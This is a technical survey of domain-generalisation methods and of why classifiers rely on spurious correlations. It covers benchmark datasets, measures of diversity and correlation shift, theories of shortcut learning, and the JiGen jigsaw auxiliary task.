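# Domain-generalisation methods for shifts in spurious correlations

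## Changed correlations and unseen domains

Domain-generalisation methods train a model on one or more kinds of data to perform well on a kind absent from training, such as sketches when the training data were photographs. Researchers have also tried these methods on a different problem, in which the new data contain nothing unfamiliar but a feature that went with the right answer in training no longer does. Such a link between a feature and the right answer, which holds in the training data but may not hold in deployment, is called a spurious correlation.

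In a well-known case, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a neural network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. On new images with the same mix of backgrounds, the network was right 97.3% of the time overall, but only 60.0% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had fitted its training images perfectly, including the rare combinations, so the weakness showed only on new images. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a similar figure for the same images, 56.5%, and identifies waterbirds on land as the worst combination.

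A network like this is a classifier, a function f that takes an input x and predicts a label y. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the function with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, which grows as the output gets further from the correct label. Every image has the same weight in this average. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so they have about 1.2% of the total weight, and a classifier that relies on the background can still have a low average loss. The background is the shortcut feature, the one that carries the spurious correlation. The bird is the stable feature, whose relation to the label is the same in training and deployment.

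Researchers usually score such classifiers by group. A group contains all examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut feature, so the bird images form four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. If deployment changes only the proportions of the groups, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. This bound does not cover images with backgrounds that belong to none of the groups.

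Dividing data into environments requires less information than dividing it into groups, which requires someone to know and record the shortcut feature. An environment is a batch of data gathered under one set of conditions, with its own correlations between features and labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the use of environments with pictures of cows and camels. If cows stand in green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass depends on circumstances. The common practice of pooling and shuffling data before training discards this evidence.

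### The datasets

Five datasets recur in this literature. Four of them test for spurious correlations and the fifth, PACS, tests for unseen kinds of data.

Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even perfect recognition of the digit gives the right label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. A network trained with ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The same training on greyscale images gave 73.0% at test. The design is harsh because colour is the better predictor in the pooled training data, right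 85% of the time against 75% for the digit, so even a learner that made the best possible use of that data would rely on colour.

Waterbirds, the dataset in the opening example, is also artificial, but less so. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. Their test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so that it has enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. When they compute average accuracy, they weight each combination by its share of the training data.

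CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and the shortcut feature is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. ERM had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

These ERM scores depend heavily on training length and regularisation. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% with standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on the size of the weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data, while average accuracy stayed above 93%. A method's gain over ERM is hard to interpret without knowing how the ERM baseline was trained.

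CivilComments presents the same problem in text. In the *WILDS* version (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a classifier must decide whether an online comment is toxic. Labels show whether each of about 448,000 comments mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Toxic comments mention some identities more often than others, and classifiers learn this association. *WILDS* groups the comments by the identity they mention and whether they are toxic, and scores a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, a classifier correctly labelled only 44.0% of the harmless comments that mention Black people and marked the rest as toxic.

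PACS instead tests generalisation to an unseen domain. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. It contains 9,991 images of seven classes, including dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth. Every style includes all seven classes, so the difficulty comes from test images that look unlike anything in training.

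### Measuring the two kinds of shift

Researchers long treated all these datasets as cases of one problem, generalisation to data from a different distribution. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) divided distribution shift into two components and gave a formula for each. Diversity shift occurs when the test data contain feature values absent from training, such as a new drawing style. Correlation shift occurs when a feature present in both training and test data relates differently to the label.

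Their formulas concern only features that do not determine the label. Write z for a value of such features, p for probabilities in training and q for probabilities at test. The possible values fall into two sets. The set S holds the values that occur in only one of the two distributions, so that p(z)·q(z) = 0, and the set T holds those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{S}\left|p(z)-q(z)\right|dz$$

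$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}\left|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\right|dz$$

The first formula adds up the probability of values that appear in only one of the two sets. The second measures how much the label probabilities change at each shared value, with a square-root weight so that values rare in either set count for little. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues assume that each label is equally frequent in training and test, and reweight the data where this is not so.

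A feature with two equally common values might agree with a binary label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. Both values occur in both sets, so S is empty and the diversity shift is 0. For each value, the probability of the agreeing label falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of the other label rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the inner sum is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Each value has weight √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so the correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8. In PACS with sketches held out, by contrast, training and test have no value in common if style is the only feature considered, so the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

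In real images z is not observed, so Ye and colleagues estimate it. They train a network to predict whether an image comes from the training or the test set. One part of the network compresses the image to eight numbers, and a second part makes the prediction from those numbers and the image's label. The label is included because a red digit is equally likely in either set, but a red digit with a given label is not, so the network has to retain colour. Next they estimate how densely each set fills the eight-dimensional space by placing a smooth bump on every data point and adding up the bumps. They then draw 10,000 points from the combined density. Points where one of the two densities is practically zero count towards diversity shift, and points where both are appreciable count towards correlation shift.

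On Colored MNIST with a single training environment and the worked example's 90% and 10% agreement, this procedure gave a diversity shift of 0.00 and a correlation shift of 0.67 ± 0.04, whereas the formula applied to colour gives 0.8. The estimates are also too low at smaller shifts, and Ye and colleagues do not say why. One explanation that fits is that the eight numbers retain the digit as well as the colour. Ye and colleagues argue that stable features can leak into the estimate harmlessly because their relation to the label does not change. This is true of the digit alone, but the formula gives a different value for digit and colour together than for colour, as the third column below shows (assuming the usual 25% label noise).

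| Colour agrees with label at test (90% in training) | Formula, colour alone | Formula, colour and digit jointly | Estimate by Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Results from estimating networks of different sizes partly support the same conclusion. On Colored MNIST, the smallest network Ye and colleagues tried had about 6,700 parameters, so it could learn little besides colour, and it gave values from 0.77 to 0.83. Most larger networks of the same type gave values between 0.57 and 0.74. But a network of another design, trained for long enough, gave values as high as 0.98, which is impossible under either reading of the formula.

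The estimates are thus good for roughly classifying a dataset but poor for fine comparisons. PACS has an estimated diversity shift of 0.81 and an estimated correlation shift of 0.00. The corresponding estimates are 0.00 and 0.55 for the standard Colored MNIST, which has two training environments, and 0.02 and 0.29 for a version of CelebA that Ye and colleagues resampled to strengthen the link between gender and hair colour in training and remove it at test. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, the diversity estimate is 1.07, which is above the theoretical maximum, and its error of 0.80 makes it close to uninformative. ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set for the standard ImageNet photographs, has an estimated correlation shift of 0.49, even though people can hardly see a difference between the two sets.

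### Other ways of dividing the problem

At about the same time, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) arrived at three categories in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*: spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift. They describe each image by a list of attributes, one of which is the label, and use a test set in which all combinations of attributes are equally common. Suppose the task is to name the shape of a coloured figure. There is a spurious correlation if most training ellipses are blue and most hearts are red. Low-data drift means that some colour is much rarer in training than at test, for example when the training set has only a handful of red figures. Unseen data shift is the limiting case of low-data drift, in which the colour is missing from training. With one label and one other attribute, spurious correlation changes the probability of the label given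 the attribute, while the other two shifts change the probability of the attribute itself.

Spurious correlation closely matches correlation shift, and unseen data shift closely matches diversity shift. Neither formula captures low-data drift. If red figures make up 1% of the training data and a third of the test data, and red appears equally often with every shape in both, then red belongs to the shared set T and its label probabilities are the same in both. Both formulas therefore return zero, although a network that has seen so few red figures may well misjudge them. In practice, low-data drift also occurs together with spurious correlation. For example, the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land are exceptions to the correlation between bird type and background, and there are also very few of them to learn from.

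Koh and colleagues classify shifts by whether the test domains appear in training, where a domain is a source or category of data such as a hospital or a demographic group. In domain generalisation the training and test domains are disjoint, while in what they call subpopulation shift the test domains all occur in training but in different proportions. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses a similar division and classes Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments as subpopulation shifts. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the terms of Ye and colleagues, and relates diversity shift to the older idea of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not.

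### Why a remedy for one shift may miss the other

When a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons fails on sketches, its internal features respond badly to lines on white paper. A method can help by making those features less sensitive to style. When the bird classifier fails on a waterbird in a forest, it recognises the forest, because it was trained on many forests, but wrongly infers from it that the bird is a landbird. Training on more varied forests would not remove that inference, since it would still lower the training loss.

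The mismatch is sharpest for domain alignment, a common approach that penalises differences between the feature distributions of the training domains. In each training environment of Colored MNIST, about half the images are red and half are green, so a classifier that uses only colour produces the same distribution of outputs in both environments and incurs no penalty. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) attributes CORAL's failure on Colored MNIST to the neglect of labels. CORAL aligns feature statistics in this way, and in tests by Ye and colleagues it came within 0.1 percentage points of ERM on that dataset. The same problem arises in domain adaptation, where the learner also has unlabelled data from the test domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that methods which match input distributions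 often align background, gender or colour instead of the features that cause the label, and reports that some of them did worse than ERM.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, define correlation shift as a change in how often each shortcut value accompanies each label, while the frequency of the labels and the appearance of the images within each group stay fixed. They show that a model's expected loss stays the same under any such shift if its output is independent of the shortcut feature given the label. For example, the outputs for waterbirds should have the same distribution on land and on water, and so should the outputs for landbirds. Matching outputs across backgrounds without regard to the label does not guarantee a constant loss. Matching the joint distribution of outputs and labels across backgrounds is impossible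 because waterbirds are not equally common on land and on water in the training data.

Researchers still had reasons to try these methods. Yi and colleagues point out that most domain-generalisation methods run unchanged if one treats each value of the shortcut feature as a domain, with pictures with water backgrounds as one domain and those with land backgrounds as another. Some methods do not need domains at all. Ye and colleagues list several that work from a single training set, including self-challenging, which mutes the most predictive features during training, and spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs. Neither uses drawing styles or anything else specific to unseen domains.

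The two failures may also share a cause. Wiles and colleagues credit Arjovsky and colleagues with the hypothesis that models generalise poorly to unseen data because of spurious correlations, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) likewise call these correlations a significant threat to domain generalisation in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. In Camelyon17, for example, a tumour classifier trained on slides from three hospitals may come to rely on quirks of their staining, which are no longer a reliable cue at a new hospital with a different stain. Under the formulas, this is pure diversity shift, because the new stain never occurred in training and only shared values can contribute to correlation shift. Yet the error comes from a spurious correlation learned at the first three hospitals, so a method that weakened the reliance on staining would help.

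## Why ordinary training relies on shortcuts

ERM can come to rely on two kinds of shortcut feature, which call for different remedies. An informative shortcut improves predictions on the training distribution even for a learner that already makes full use of the stable feature. A shortcut is redundant if the stable feature alone determines the label, so that the best possible classifier ignores everything else. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that the common explanations of shortcut learning cover only informative shortcuts, although networks also rely on redundant ones.

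### Informative shortcuts

The shortcut in Colored MNIST is informative, since colour is right for 85% of the pooled training images and the digit's shape for only 75%. Among images with the same label, colour and shape vary independently, so their evidence adds up when expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels:

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 1.73\qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx 1.10$$

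If colour and shape indicate the same label, their log-odds add up to 2.83, which gives that label a probability of 94%. If they conflict, the log-odds favour colour's label by about 0.64, which gives it a probability of 65%. The best predictor for the training data therefore always outputs the label that colour indicates, and shape affects only its confidence. The ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues behaved much like this predictor, but its training accuracy was slightly above the 85% that colour allows, so it must also have memorised some individual images.

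A better optimiser or a larger dataset would not solve this problem, because a learner that came closer to the training optimum would do worse at test. A solution has to use information that the pooled data lack, such as the fact that colour is more reliable in one environment than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both.

In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird determines the label, so a classifier that recognised every bird would gain nothing from the background. The network trained by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues still relied on the background, which raises the question of why training arrives at a function that uses it when a better one exists. The two cases are harder to separate in practice, because a network that cannot reliably recognise the bird in a small or cluttered image does gain information from the background.

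### Gradient starvation

One explanation starts from the loss function. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, also called log-loss. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, it depends only on the margin m, which is the label multiplied by the logit, the network's raw output score before conversion into a probability. A large positive margin means that the network is confidently right. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and gradient descent changes the weights w in response to an example by an amount proportional to

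$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\;y\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}$$

The fraction at the front scales the example's effect on the weights. It is 0.5 at margin 0, where training begins, 0.12 at margin 2 and 0.018 at margin 4. An example that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore has almost no further effect, whichever feature produced that confidence. If the confidence came from the background, the network then learns little from the bird in the same image.

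Rare exceptions limit how much a learned shortcut weakens the training signal for other features. Suppose that 95 of 100 images fit the background rule and the network has learned only the background. The background's contribution to the logit grows until the two groups' gradients cancel, at ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94. Each of the 95 images then contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.05 and each of the 5 exceptions 0.95, for a total of 4.75 per group. For the bird feature, the two groups' gradients point in the same direction and add up to 9.5, compared with 50 at the start of training. The signal for learning the bird has fallen by about four-fifths, and half of what remains comes from the five exceptions.

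Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this idea into a formal theory. They study a linearised network, one so wide that its outputs change almost linearly with its weights during training. This is known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The training of such a network depends on a matrix Φ that records how much a small change in each weight would change the logit of each example. Pezeshki and colleagues multiply each example's row by its label and factorise the result:

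$$Y\Phi = U S V^{\top}$$

Each row of Vᵀ is a direction in the space of weights, and they define these directions as the network's features. The diagonal matrix S contains the strength s of each feature, and U contains the amount of each feature in each example. The network's response to a feature, z, is the sum of all the margins, each weighted by the amount of that feature in the example. Feature i starves feature j if

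$$\frac{d z_j^{*}}{d(s_i^{2})}<0$$

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In other words, a stronger feature i would leave the trained network less responsive to feature j.

The theorem covers a two-class task with two features of unequal strength, where the model is trained with cross-entropy and a small penalty on weight size. If the features are coupled, so that an example dominated by one also contains a little of the other, the stronger feature reduces how much the model learns of the weaker one. The proof assumes that U is close to the identity matrix, so each feature belongs almost entirely to its own example or block of examples. A background that appears in nearly every image does not obviously fit this assumption.

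Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line separated the classes with a small gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. They illustrate the general problem with a borrowed thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network can find the best moves by following the arrows, so training on the book does not push it to learn chess. They think gradient starvation can also help when the dominant feature remains reliable at test time, because it discourages overfitting.

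LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for a two-layer network without linearising it. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. The third number is a shortcut that agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. The shortcut's weights grow exponentially and have a head start, because the shortcut predicts the label on its own and neither XOR input does. Once the examples that fit the shortcut have large margins, the XOR weights grow at a rate that is exponentially small in those margins. If λ is far below 1/ln d, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn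 XOR if the shortcut were absent.

With a fixed share of exceptions, however, the suppression seems to be temporary. In a simplified one-neuron version of the model, the margin due to the shortcut settles at ln((1−λ)/λ), the same balance point as in the example of 100 images. The stable feature then grows exponentially at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%, so reducing the exceptions from 5% to 0.1% causes a twentyfold delay. In simulations of the full network with enough exceptions, the XOR feature emerged after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly, although some of its neurons kept the shortcut.

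These networks receive fresh examples at every step, so they cannot reduce their loss by memorising the exceptions to the shortcut. In practice, networks see the same images many times. They can fit the exceptions in other ways, such as memorisation, while the stable feature is still weak, and the exceptions then also stop strengthening that feature.

### The maximum-margin account

Puli and colleagues offer a rival explanation centred on this kind of memorisation. In their test task, each input has 300 coordinates. One is the stable feature, which always equals the label. Another is a shortcut, scaled up by a factor of 10, that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. The other 298 are random noise. A linear model could reach zero loss using only the stable coordinate.

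One such model, trained on 1,000 examples, classified all of them correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its test accuracy did not rise above chance even after 50,000 passes through the data. The optimiser had not got stuck, since the training loss had fallen to around 10⁻⁹. On new data, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it did not. A two-layer network trained on similar data also stayed below 40% accuracy on test examples.

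Their explanation rests on a known property of log-loss. When a linear model can separate the classes, scaling up the separating weights always reduces the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. Their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Training therefore favours features that can provide those margins with small weights.

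The stable coordinate needs a weight of 1 to give a margin of 1, so its squared weight is 1. The shortcut coordinate is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 gives the majority the same margin with a squared weight of only 0.01. It also gives each exception a margin of −1, which the noise weights must raise by 2. The model can do this by setting the noise weights to a small multiple of the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Because this sum includes each exception's own noise vector, the exceptions' margins rise in proportion to the number of noise dimensions d. The margins of the other examples shift at random by amounts that grow only with √d. Ignoring these random shifts, the squared noise weights for k exceptions sum to about 4k/d. With 10 exceptions and 10,000 noise dimensions, the squared weights on the shortcut and the noise sum to about 0.014, far less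 than the 1 needed for the stable coordinate. New exceptions have different noise, so the noise weights no longer help and the model's prediction follows the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues prove that maximum-margin classifiers behave this way for data of this form. With high probability, the shortcut contributes more to the output than the stable feature does, and accuracy on new exceptions is no better than chance. This holds if the training set and the scale of the shortcut are large enough, fewer than a tenth of the training examples are exceptions, and the inputs have many more dimensions than there are exceptions. Their experiment supports the same conclusion, but its inputs have too few dimensions for the theorem to apply. The theorem requires the number of dimensions to exceed k ln(3n) times a constant, where k is the number of exceptions and n is the number of training examples. With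 about 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, k ln(3n) is already about 800, and the constant in the proof is far above 1.

Penalising squared weights, the usual remedy for overfitting, helped little in this task. In a version with 800 coordinates, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and larger penalties reduced it again. Puli and colleagues suggest that limiting the size of the weights favours the feature with the largest scale, which is the shortcut. They argue instead for losses that push all margins towards the same value. These include a penalty on squared logits that Pezeshki and colleagues had derived from the starvation theory.

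Puli and colleagues use their linear task to argue against that theory. The theorem on starvation requires U to be close to the identity, which means the vectors that represent any two examples must be almost orthogonal, with an inner product far below 1. In the linear task, when two examples have the same label and shortcut value, the shortcut contributes 100 to their inner product, the stable feature contributes 1 and the noise contributes a random amount. The theorem therefore does not apply, yet the model still relies on the shortcut and the logit penalty corrects this.

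This objection limits the theorem's scope but does not rule out starvation in the linear task, where examples the model already classifies confidently contribute less to the gradient, as they do elsewhere. Both accounts rely on the shape of log-loss at large margins, but they mainly describe different stages of training. Starvation concerns the order in which a network learns features, while the maximum-margin result concerns the weights that training eventually approaches. In the maximum-margin account, the model uses noise to fit the exceptions, whereas the starvation theory does not treat them separately.

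Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins are only part of the cause. They analyse linear networks on data that form clusters, such as landbirds on land or landbirds on water, with random variation within each cluster. Features that correspond to large clusters have larger eigenvalues, which means that the network learns them faster. They also keep more influence after training with squared error, a loss that does not reward ever larger margins. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster that makes up a share π of the data contributes with weight

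$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}$$

where σ² is the variance within clusters. With σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data has a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% has a weight of 0.33. With no variance, both weights would be 1. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty on squared logits becomes very strong, the relative weights approach those of squared-error training, so they still favour the shortcut.

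This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, but the two results concern different data. Puli and colleagues prove that in their linear task, with fewer dimensions than examples, a classifier with equal margins on all examples must use only the stable feature. Their stable coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, so a linear model can give every example the same margin. In the clusters of Lim and colleagues, every direction is noisy, so no linear model can do this, and the common clusters have more influence on the resulting compromise. Real images are more like the noisy clusters.

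Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA. The labels its predictions followed were better aligned with the network's fast-learning directions than the true labels were. But they chose those labels by inspecting the predictions, so the result describes shortcuts the network had already adopted and would not identify them in advance.

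### Simplicity bias

Many authors attribute shortcut learning to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions over complex ones. Shah and colleagues (2020) reported an extreme form of it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. One of their datasets joins a handwritten digit to a photograph from CIFAR, a collection of small colour images. A 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image determines the label. The networks still separated the classes perfectly when they randomised the photographs, but performance fell to chance when they randomised the digits. The result held across several architectures and persisted with larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles.

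These networks can use the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studied the same dataset, treated the top-ranked components of the networks' spectra as their most important features, and found networks that do use the photograph.

Researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because the field had no general definition of a feature, and it defines the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) measures simplicity by description length. In this theory, a learner behaves like a program that compresses the labels, and the total description includes both its rule and the information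 needed to specify the labels that the rule leaves uncertain. A complex feature replaces a simple shortcut only when it shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule.

Suppose the background predicts the label 95% of the time and the bird always does. Encoding the labels takes about 0.29 bits per image with the background rule and none with the bird rule. If the bird rule itself takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 images. In the dataset of digits and photographs, the simple rule makes no errors, so the complex rule would give a longer total description however much data there was. Kasetty and colleagues also predict the reverse problem, in which more data leads a learner to adopt a complex but unreliable cue, and they report that networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly synthetic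 benchmark.

Other theories show how simplicity combines with group imbalance. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network and give each feature a strength β, which is its size in the input. The shortcut wins the early race if

$$\beta_{\text{stable}}^{3}<\beta_{\text{shortcut}}^{3}\,(2\alpha-1)$$

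where α is the share of the training data that fits the shortcut. At the 95% of Waterbirds, a shortcut only 4% stronger than the stable feature meets this condition. At 60% it would have to be 71% stronger, and in balanced data the gradient on the shortcut is zero from the start.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive the same condition, but without the cubes, for a linearised network. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, at intervals during training, fed it backgrounds and birds separately. For landbirds on land, the logits from backgrounds alone converged much faster than those from birds alone.

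Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why the network fails to learn a more predictive feature later. They add that both features in their task are linear, so a preference for linear over non-linear functions cannot explain the outcome. This second objection depends on how simplicity is defined, because their shortcut is scaled up tenfold, which makes it the simpler feature under a measure based on variance or input size. The first objection is stronger, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's results support it, since their simulated network eventually learned the complex feature when given fresh data and enough exceptions to the shortcut. A preference for simple features explains why the network learns the shortcut first, but its continued reliance on the shortcut needs a further cause, such as very rare exceptions or memorisation.

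### Overparameterisation

Memorisation is easiest for overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit the training data perfectly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that enlarging a model well beyond the size needed for a perfect fit can raise its error on minority groups while its average error falls. They attribute this to the model's tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. A model that classifies images by their background has to memorise only the few whose background is unusual for their class.

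They also found that giving the minority more weight in the loss failed to help large models, whereas discarding part of the majority worked. The maximum-margin account explains this difference. Reweighting doesn't change the maximum-margin solution, because every example must have a margin of at least 1 whatever its weight. Discarding majority examples removes some of these constraints and changes the balance between the two groups.

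A model can prefer a shortcut without being overparameterised. Puli and colleagues' linear model had 300 parameters and was trained on 1,000 examples, and their theorem also holds with fewer dimensions than examples if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough. In their account, the preference depends on the inputs having many dimensions relative to the number of exceptions.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, identify a different effect of model size that does not depend on log-loss. They study regression with squared error, where the label depends only on the stable feature and noise. With enough data, ordinary linear regression learns almost no dependence on the shortcut. A ridge penalty, which adds the sum of squared weights to the loss, creates this dependence.

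A ridge penalty can make regression use a shortcut even when a stable feature fully determines the label. Suppose the label equals a stable feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with a shortcut, and both features have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, regression gives the stable feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the weights become 0.725 and 0.225, because spreading the weight over two correlated features reduces the sum of squared weights.

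Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when the network is trained without one. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the non-linearity between the layers. In their experiments, a common non-linearity (tanh) produced a hidden penalty of about 0.05, and the network clearly relied on the shortcut. With an almost linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and the network used the shortcut practically not at all. An ordinary two-layer network, with both layers trained, also relied on shortcuts in Colored MNIST and in CIFAR photographs of boats and trucks when trained with little or no explicit penalty.

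In one analysis of ridge regression, with enough data, the penalty that minimises error on new data from the training distribution lies in a range where increasing the penalty makes the model rely more on the shortcut. Someone who tunes the penalty on ordinary validation data will therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut, even though the label does not depend on it.

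## Self-supervised auxiliary tasks

Once a shortcut classifies most training images correctly, the classification loss provides little gradient for learning the stable feature. A second task on the same images could provide more. Self-supervised tasks are convenient for this because their targets come from the images, so they need no extra labels. In joint training, the network learns the self-supervised task and the class labels at the same time, with the self-supervised loss as an auxiliary loss. In self-supervised pretraining, the network learns the self-supervised task first and the class labels afterwards. Evidence about one approach may not apply to the other, because the class labels don't influence the features formed during pretraining.

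### The jigsaw method

*Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (Carlucci, D'Innocente et al., 2019) introduced a joint method called JiGen. It cuts a training image into a 3 × 3 grid, shuffles the nine tiles and reassembles them into an image of the original size. Of the 362,880 possible arrangements, JiGen uses only 30, which differ from one another in as many positions as possible. The network has to identify the arrangement, which is an ordinary classification task with 30 classes.

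The two tasks share every layer except the last. On top of the shared layers sit two output layers, or heads, one for the object and one for the arrangement. Training minimises

$$\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x_j,y_j)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{k}\mathcal{L}_{\text{jigsaw}}(z_k,p_k)$$

where x is an unshuffled image with label y, z is an image whose tiles are in arrangement p, and α is the weight of the puzzle. The correct order is one of the 30 arrangements, so the puzzle loss also covers unshuffled images. The classification loss leaves out shuffled images because shuffling makes objects harder to recognise. Each batch mixes the two kinds, for example 60% unshuffled and 40% shuffled. At test time only the object head is used, and the method needs no environment or group labels.

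Carlucci and colleagues tested JiGen on unseen domains. Besides PACS, they used VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, and Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | JiGen |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| VLCS, AlexNet | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 60.5% | 61.2% |

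With AlexNet, most of the gain on PACS came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 65.2%. Accuracy on photographs fell by a point. The average gain of 1.9 points is small compared with the differences between baselines, which ranged from 65.3% to 71.5% across five papers that reported ordinary AlexNet training on PACS. JiGen's baseline was the highest of the five, so a weak baseline does not explain the gain. The method was also fairly insensitive to its settings. Varying the number of arrangements from 5 to 1,000 changed average accuracy by about 1.5 points, and accuracy almost always stayed above the baseline.

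Puzzles were much less effective as pretraining. Networks pretrained only on puzzles and then fine-tuned on PACS reached about 59.5% accuracy. A network with a separate branch for each tile, pretrained on object labels, reached 62.7%, and adding the puzzle loss during fine-tuning raised this to 64.9%. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that solving puzzles without labels loses semantic information that helps across domains.

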